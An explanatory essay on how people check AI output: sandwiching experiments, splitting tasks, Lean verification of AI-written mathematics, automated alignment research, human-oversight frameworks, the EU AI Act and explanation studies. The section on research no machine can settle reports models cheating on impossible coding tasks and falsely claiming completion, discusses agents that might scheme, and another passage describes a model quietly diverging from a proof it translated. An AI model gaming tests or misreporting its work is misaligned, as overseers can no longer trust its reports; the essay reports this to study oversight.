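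Long work is hard to check even when the criteria are clear. A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose skips steps, which the reader has to be able to fill in. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, consisting of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that several AI systems the group tested confidently produced proofs of all ten, but expert review found only two correct. OpenAI's experts also had difficulty checking proofs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one of the company's own attempts, which it had been confident about, was incorrect.

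Many tasks have no agreed test of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. A fuzzy task can still be easy to check; for example, people can recognise a bus in a picture without being able to define one. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically wrong. One example is the luminiferous aether, a medium through which most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled. They believed this despite a lack of evidence, so asking several experts instead of one would not have helped.

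### Sandwiching

To test whether a method helps people judge work beyond their expertise, researchers need a way to find out the right answers. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design for this, now called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model's knowledge falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help, using the method being tested. The experts take no part until the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

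In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested how well non-experts could answer difficult questions with the help of an AI assistant that was often wrong. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and questions about long passages that they had too little time to read properly. They used the assistant through ordinary conversation. On the exam questions, people who talked to the model got about 75% right, compared with about 57% for people alone and 66% for the model alone. The estimate for experts was about 90%.

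These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because models have improved so much that their scores on such exams no longer fall between those of the two groups. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a harder set of science questions on which specialists scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields spent about half an hour on each question with full access to the web and scored 34%, where guessing would give 25%. Searching the web therefore did little to replace expertise, and the specialists were wrong often enough to be an unreliable standard.

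A more recent study by Shi and colleagues gave a less encouraging result than Bowman's. Raters who saw the model's candidate answers were about as accurate overall as raters who didn't, so the help didn't bring them up to the model's level. The assisted raters read short reasons and couldn't question the model, which was only slightly more accurate than they were to begin with. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell which difference mattered. Other experiments have given the non-expert an AI critic or had two models debate in front of them.

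Sandwiching also can't directly test the case people worry about most, in which no expert exists. It can only show that a method works where experts can grade the results, and researchers then have to argue that it will also work where no expert can.

### Splitting the work into parts

If a whole task is too hard to judge, people may still be able to judge its pieces. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described in 2018, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. The person and the copies together should do better than one copy alone, so the developer trains a new model to produce the combined answer directly. The developer then gives the person copies of the new model and repeats the process with harder questions. The 2018 experiments used algorithmic puzzles, with a computer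 program in place of the person. They showed that the training could work, but didn't test whether people can split up real questions well.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, applies a similar idea to rating outputs. A person rating a novel might use one model to summarise the plot, another to check the grammar and a third to track how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, so people should find it easier to rate and train the models that do them. If one of the tasks is still too hard to judge, people can train more models to help them judge it.

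In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried splitting on whole books. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries until one remained. A rater could judge any step by reading only the text that went into it. When people who had read the books judged the final summaries, about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people. Many of the others read like lists of events. Splitting carries this risk in general. A detail in chapter 2 may only become important in chapter 30, and a rater who sees only chapter 2 can't tell that its summary should include that detail.

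Small errors also add up. Suppose a final answer is right only if all 20 of its sub-answers are right, each sub-answer still has a 5% chance of being wrong after one person checks it, and a second checker would catch 70% of the remaining errors. It then matters a lot whether some errors fool everybody.

| Checking | Sub-answers still wrong | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 36% |
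| Second checker, no shared blind spots | 1.5% | 74% |
| Second checker, two-fifths of remaining errors fool everybody | 2.9% | 56% |
| Unlimited further checkers, same blind spots | 2% | 67% |

(The last column assumes that errors in different sub-answers are independent.) Some tasks are less fragile. If the 20 sub-answers are cost estimates that somebody adds up, an overestimate in one can offset an underestimate in another, but an argument in which each step depends on the last doesn't have this protection.

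*Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes two objections to existing proposals for judging work by splitting it into parts. The first is that some parts will still need difficult judgement, such as deciding how relevant one experiment on a specially built model is to whether a future AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). The paper accepts that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but does not say how often this is true.

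The second objection concerns how to combine the parts when their errors are related. The paper imagines ten research papers that each provide evidence that an agent isn't scheming. To use invented numbers, suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50% and each paper independently halves the odds. The probability then falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the papers are worthless and the probability returns to 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, or fifty times higher, although each paper is as convincing as before. A person who checks the papers one at a time won't notice this unless somebody asks what the papers have in common.

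### Letting a machine check the steps

Another remedy is to put the work into a form that a computer can check. Programmers do this with unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose someone asks a model for a function that sorts a list, and tests only that the output is in order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The test also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. Even then, it covers only the lists that someone thought to try. And if the same model writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding of the request into both, and the wrong code will pass.

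A formal proof covers every case, and software can check it. In the programming language Lean, people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small core program accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. The reader doesn't have to trust the author or follow their reasoning. They do need to check that the proof contains no placeholders for missing steps and no added assumptions, both of which software can report. They also need to confirm that the formal statement expresses what the author meant.

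Software can't fully take over the job of checking that a Lean statement matches the intended theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's commentary on an earlier OpenAI release, points out that a mistranslated statement causes no visible failure and produces a theorem that is true but not the one anybody wanted. Small details can cause this. With ordinary counting numbers, for example, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied symbol for symbol from a paper may mean something else. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments in that release also translated them into Lean. This matters little for the proofs, since Lean checks them whoever wrote them, but someone else should read the statements.

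On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others, one because it contained a sign error and two because they relied on the faulty construction. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign.

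The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only what people had found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without those, outsiders can't tell how often it writes convincing but wrong proofs, and readers need that rate to decide how suspicious to be.

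Lean also doesn't show whether a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field. Infobae reports that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof.

A Lean proof can be correct while the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They wrote a faulty proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean. The model used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the model's version might think the faulty proof was sound.

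Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using derivatives of another function up to four orders higher. The corresponding Lean result needs derivatives up to five orders higher, which makes it weaker, and its bound comes from a different calculation. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

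Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out comparing one lemma with its Lean counterpart. When the researchers pointed Astra to the relevant lemma, it found the mismatch in under four minutes.

How much the mismatch matters depends on what the checker wants to know. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the formal statement, run Lean and ignore the paper. This resembles the earlier case of an unfaithful justification that still lets a reader verify the answer. Someone who wants to use a lemma from the paper, or to learn why the theorem is true, has to check the paper as well, which is hard work here. The mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing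 (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages, which would take about 55 hours to read once at twenty minutes a page.

Outsiders can't check some AI results because the work hasn't been released. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and that the physicists want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

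### Research that no machine can settle

Much research has no formal statement to prove and no test to run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines what could go wrong if AI agents did a growing share of the research meant to keep their successors safe. In the plan it describes, each generation of agents helps to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, meaning an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. The paper sets aside the possibility that the agents deliberately sabotage the work. It argues that the assessment could be badly wrong anyway, for these reasons:

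1. Researchers can't safely put a powerful agent where it could do serious harm and see what happens. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much the results say about the real question.
2. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Agents that learn from it will make mistakes, and reviewers with the same flaws will miss them.
3. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
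4. Agents can write more than people have time to read, their errors tend to coincide because they share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and some of their arguments may be beyond any human reader.
5. Science usually corrects its errors through later work. Here the first sign of an error could be the release of a dangerous system.

This argument is about future systems, and the paper's evidence from current ones supports only part of it. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers will miss it. The paper also says that people can currently catch many such errors relatively easily.

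The best reply is probably that researchers can find out how flawed their judgement is while mistakes still do little harm. They can give reviewers finished research whose outcome is known, hide errors in it and count how many the reviewers catch, then test better ways of reviewing. The paper proposes experiments like these. Reviewers are also often short of time. Someone who could judge a piece of work in a month may have only an hour, and AI help that made the check faster would close much of that gap. Human safety research contains undetected errors too, so imperfect automated research could still be better than what people would produce in the same time.

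The paper answers that doing well on questions with known outcomes may not carry over to questions nobody can test, and that deciding whether it does is itself a fuzzy judgement. So the disagreement is mainly about whether that skill transfers, and neither side has much direct evidence. The reply seems stronger for early agents, whose work people can still follow, than for agents whose arguments nobody can follow.

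### What the original authors caught

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at expert review under unusually good conditions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments to write its own paper. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission. These reviewers had spent months on the same question and knew where the difficulties were.

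The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and were confident in their scores. The agents had done the engineering without help, and their literature reviews impressed the reviewers. Most of the faults were in the choice of experiments and in the conclusions. One agent was trying to detect when a model is given data unlike its training data. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that there were no useful signals of this kind. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A checker could have verified each experiment separately and found nothing wrong, because the error was in what the agent inferred from them.

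The agents' AI reviewers also raised many of the same objections. The last AI review of that paper pointed out that failures with six hand-designed statistics didn't establish a general conclusion. But the AI reviews listed the fatal problems next to many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats rather than rethinking the research. The other reviewer, David Africa, found the resulting text so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done, even after the organisers had asked for a more readable version.

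The experiment included no good papers, so it can't show how often the human or AI reviewers would reject one. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers, which might reject everything. It also applies to the human reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. No one planted errors in the papers, so the number of errors the reviewers missed is unknown. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings, but two questions are still very few. The team plans to test newer models.

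Ordinary expert review is much less reliable than this. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The reviewers in the new study had a large advantage over such committees because they had already spent months on the question. Few people who want an agent to answer a question have done that, and each review still took days.

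## Time, authority and responsibility

A checker who spots an error still has to stop the action or correct the output, and may lack the time, permission or motive to do so. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the checker flagged 35 of the 50 errors and missed 15. If only 80% of those flags lead to a correction, another 7 errors reach the user, for a total of 22. Raising the hit rate from 70% to 90% would cut the total to 14. Acting on every flag would cut it to 15, even if the checker got no better at spotting errors.

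### What an overseer needs

Researchers and lawmakers call the wider job of watching an AI system and stepping in when necessary human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of the job, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** They can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A stop button that doesn't work doesn't count.
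- **Epistemic access.** They know enough to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. They don't need to know everything about the system.
- **Self-control.** They can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests proper weight. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use the power to override it to do harm.

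On this account, the first three conditions also define moral responsibility for an outcome. So someone who had no time to read a case, and therefore couldn't have known about the error in it, isn't morally responsible for missing it, regardless of their job description. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying their definition directly to law, where responsibility has several meanings.

Working conditions can undermine more than one of these at once. If a warning leaves only seconds to react, the overseer may not understand it in time or may be too late to override the system. Conflicting duties can weaken someone's intentions. For example, a hiring manager may have to invite only the best candidates and also correct the AI's unfair rankings, which can mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. Accountability may lead people to look more carefully because they expect to explain their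 decisions, but if they have to file a report each time they override the system, they may let a wrong output stand. In signal detection terms, the extra work of reporting raises their threshold for flagging an output.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues say that empirical research is needed to establish how much different working conditions matter. An organisation could also believe that it meets all four and still have overseers who catch very little. Gaube and colleagues avoid this problem by judging oversight on whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

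### One scan, from cue to intervention

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. One of its worked examples is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, while a radiologist interprets the images and signs the report. Suppose a patient moved during the scan, and the software therefore gives a low probability of bleeding although there is a small bleed. To prevent harm, five things have to go right:

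1. The cue has to be available. The bleed is visible as a small bright area, and the radiologist can open the image. But the software also helps to order the worklist, so the low score may leave the scan waiting behind others.
2. The radiologist has to detect the cue. They may be busy and interrupted, and the software has just suggested that there is nothing to find.
3. They have to interpret it correctly. Harmless calcium deposits can also look bright, so the radiologist might compare earlier scans and the patient's symptoms. It also helps to know that movement makes the software less reliable.
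4. They have to be able to act. The radiologist in this example has the authority to override the software, write a different report and alert the neurosurgeons. Someone who needed a senior colleague's permission might not.
5. The action has to be feasible at that moment. If the scan has waited for hours, a correct report may come too late to change the treatment.

If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. A hospital that tested only whether its radiologists can see bleeds on scans would greatly overestimate its protection.

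The radiologist can correct this patient's report but can't fix the software. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which senior clinicians and safety staff look for patterns over weeks or months. If many overrides involve patients who moved, these staff can restrict the software's use or ask the vendor to retrain it. They can spot such patterns only if radiologists report their corrections. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts.

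Dividing the work this way also creates a risk. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might have left it to the other. They tested the framework this way in four domains to see whether it helped people think through their arrangements. They did not test whether it reduced errors.

### When output outgrows review

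In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of its results cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

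| | Before the mandate | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

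These figures imply that for every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were 310 by the end, and that the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were commenting on more changes than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. Those who approved without comment may still have read the code carefully, but the records don't show how long anyone looked.

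Review seems to have thinned because there was much more of it to do, not because reviewers approved AI-written code with little scrutiny. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for their size. Changes the company labelled AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the mandate, they also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

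The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful review, not by making that review faster. Among merged changes with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging before the surge, and at least about 73 hours in 2026.

### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, whereas it might have risen if weaker review was letting more faults through. Authors followed AI-labelled changes with a bug fix more often than they did other changes, but the difference was almost the same for new features. They were busier in general, but did not spend a larger part of their effort on repairs.

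This is reasonable evidence against a sudden rise in faults that people would notice quickly, but poor evidence that review was still working, because developers revert a faulty change only if somebody finds the fault. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 merged changes used to contain a serious fault, and developers found and reverted half of them. If 40 now contain one and developers find and revert only a quarter, there are still 10 reverts per 1,000 changes, but the faults left in the product have risen from 10 to 30. Developers who no longer read much of the code might well find fewer of its faults later.

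The revert rate can also miss faults, because developers can repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and security holes or code that is hard to maintain may take months to cause trouble. The merge rate is even less informative, as He and colleagues point out, because lenient reviewers merge more changes.

The same data also fit more favourable explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the old human reviews may never have caught many serious faults. The company could test these explanations by planting faults in some changes, or by having experts re-examine a random sample of the changes that nobody commented on.

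This is also a single company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found more mixed results across 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, a share that stayed roughly constant. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a minority who submit many pull requests. In repositories that stayed active throughout, the review rate for heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to about 40%.

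### What overseers asked for

People who can't check everything have to choose what to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, watched psychologists and computer scientists face this problem in four workshops. An AI model had marked 82 answers to exam questions in their own fields, and the participants had 20 minutes to find its mistakes, less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the marking. Afterwards the participants discussed what would have helped, and in a second session they built paper models of the software they wanted.

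Many had tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches. Some worked out where the AI was strong or weak and looked for points it had wrongly awarded. Others concentrated on borderline cases or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

Checking the 20 answers closest to a grade boundary would give the overseer a minute for each. If mistakes are equally common everywhere, this covers only about a quarter of them, but those are the ones most likely to change a student's grade. Choosing the enjoyable tests keeps the overseer motivated, but there is no reason to expect more mistakes in those tests.

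Faas and colleagues grouped the participants' requests under four headings:

- a clear account of their role, tasks and responsibilities
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions
- a chance to contribute something meaningful to the work
- contact with other overseers and with the AI

The first two correspond closely to epistemic access. The others are mainly about motivation, which Sterz and colleagues also treat as necessary, since an overseer who has stopped caring won't look hard. But the workshops were small and recorded what people wanted. Nobody has shown that people would catch more marking errors with the software they designed, and the ratings in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed that preferences can be a poor guide to this.

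### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, a category defined by risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

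- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, that these people can be employees who use the system in their work or outsiders. Private users have no duty to oversee the system.

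These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The list covers knowledge and power fairly well but doesn't directly cover time, so an employer could appoint a trained overseer with a working stop button and give them 15 seconds per case. It is unclear whether that would count as effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means, because following the technical standards that European bodies are drafting will only create a presumption that an organisation has complied.

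The Act's item on automation bias calls for overseers to be aware of the bias, which is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions do not prevent the bias, so an overseer who knows about it can still accept a wrong answer. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the Act singles out this bias when tiredness, low motivation and other biases can do similar damage.

### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

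Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. A typical case is a judge who sees a computer's estimate of how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial, and then decides whether to follow it. Green's argument runs roughly as follows:

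1. Governments permit an algorithm in important decisions on condition that a person oversees it.
2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the danger in place, but it makes a faulty or unsuitable algorithm look acceptable.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

The evidence on missed errors and over-reliance gives the second step considerable support, though Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. The third step is harder to test because it assumes that governments would have been more careful without the reassurance of a human overseer, when some might have used the same algorithm with no check at all. The fourth step doesn't depend on how good overseers are on average. Gaube and colleagues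 also warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. This is most unjust when the overseer lacked the time or power to prevent the failure, because the overseer was then not morally responsible for it under Sterz and colleagues' definition.

Green would make agencies justify each system in writing before they adopt it, including evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval. He would reject any algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision, however good the overseers are. But he doesn't want to ban governments from using algorithms altogether, or to let algorithms make decisions without human oversight.

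Defenders of oversight have moved some way towards this position. Sterz and colleagues think it premature to dismiss oversight before anyone has said clearly what would make it effective, but they are equally wary of writing it into law without that clarity. In their seminar report, Langer and colleagues call for measuring how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, and for comparing different designs. They expect organisations to reach effective oversight only by repeated testing and revision, whereas Green wants the evidence before an agency starts using the system. Testing in use gives more realistic evidence, but any failures in the meantime harm the people affected by the system.

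An evidence requirement would need a test with enough errors. If a regulator wanted to be reasonably sure that overseers catch more than 70% of errors, the overseers would have to catch about 42 of 50 planted errors before the usual 95% margin of error excluded 70%. The test would also have to match the caseload that overseers will have in practice. At the software company, a test from early 2025 would have provided little evidence about how well reviewers caught errors a year later, when they were handling twice as many changes.

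## Which explanations and evidence help a checker

A checker with enough time and the authority to act still needs a way to tell which outputs are wrong. Many AI tools therefore show supporting material with the answer, such as a written explanation, highlighted words, links to sources or the model's stated confidence. In experiments, much of this material has made people more likely to accept the answer without making them much better at judging it. The material that did help mostly gave people something they could check for themselves, or made that checking easier.

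### More agreement, right or wrong

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, an explanation that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about which answers are wrong. Researchers have often reported that explanations improve people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight such results, and in each case the AI alone had done better than the people using it. In one study, people sorting hotel reviews into genuine and fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

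For their own experiments, Bansal's team chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that agreeing with it more often would not by itself raise accuracy. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the AI or people alone in every condition, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

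Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found much the same with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They had 80 online workers, 16 in each of five conditions, judge whether claims were true. Half the claims were false, and their writers had designed them to fool people. In three of the conditions, people's accuracy was as follows:

| What people saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
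|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims, so people would have done slightly better by always following it. People with the explanation disagreed with ChatGPT on 35% of the claims it got wrong (hits) and 13% of the claims it got right (false alarms), which gives a d′ of about 0.7. For people with the paragraphs, who never saw ChatGPT's verdict, d′ was about 0.9. The groups were too small for that difference to mean much, and the explanation mainly changed how often people agreed with ChatGPT.

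People were also faster with the explanation, taking about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs. But they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Even when the quotes or reasoning were wrong, many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted Wikipedia.

One remedy is to show people arguments for both sides. In another condition, Si's team paired a ChatGPT argument that the claim was true with one that it was false. For a true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune, the opposing argument pointed to proposals for future missions, which don't refute it. Seeing both arguments reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the paragraphs. They also lost useful information, since they couldn't tell which verdict ChatGPT favoured. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, highlighting the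 words supporting both possible verdicts likewise reduced over-reliance, but gave worse results overall than highlighting only the words supporting the AI's own verdict.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow the line and confirm the answer if it crosses no walls. A path that does cross a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through.

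The same kind of explanation can let someone verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If the AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader can check this from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. But if the AI says a reviewer liked a film, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough, because the last line of the review may call the film terrible. Even if the highlight faithfully shows which words influenced the AI, the reader still has to read the whole review.

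Even an inaccurate AI is useful if its explanations let people verify its answers perfectly. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can take its answer in those cases and use their own judgement in the rest, for an accuracy of 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82%.

Fok and Weld tested the argument on 29 earlier results, which they sorted by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and report no safeguard against knowing the results as they sorted. In one of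 the five, the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people questioned an assistant that was often wrong, which is a much looser kind of verification than following a path through a maze.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that the effort needed to do a task varies, as does the effort needed to check an explanation. In an experiment using mazes with highlighted paths, they found that explanations can reduce over-reliance without any design that forces people to think first.

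Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI is wrong about one maze in five. Someone who checks by solving every maze, at a minute each, spends an average of five minutes for each error found. If they can check by following the highlighted path, which takes ten seconds, that falls to 50 seconds. On an easy maze that anyone can solve in ten seconds, the path saves no time, so it gives people no new reason to check. The view that people check less when checking takes more effort also fits the survey respondents who told Kelley and colleagues that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI.

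But mazes are unusual. Many of the experiments in Fok and Weld's list asked people to predict things like whether a defendant would reoffend. No explanation can prove a prediction like that, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the person nor the AI can know.

### A score for justifications

A justification can mislead a checker by hiding errors or by casting doubt on correct answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu et al.) proposes the balanced verifiability score, which covers both problems. Raters judge each answer first without its justification and then with it. The answers are divided into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was correct. The score is the average of the four groups' accuracy rates on the second verdict.

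The table gives the accuracy in each cell for two raters who learn nothing from the justification:

| Answer | First verdict | Rater who accepts everything | Rater who repeats the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted it | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected it | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Rejected it | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Accepted it | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rejecting everything also scores 0.5. A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justification helped. Someone who judges each answer afresh on both occasions, with an independent 80% chance of being right each time, would score 0.8 even if the justification were a blank page. Comparing two justifications for the same answers is therefore safer than drawing strong conclusions from a single score.

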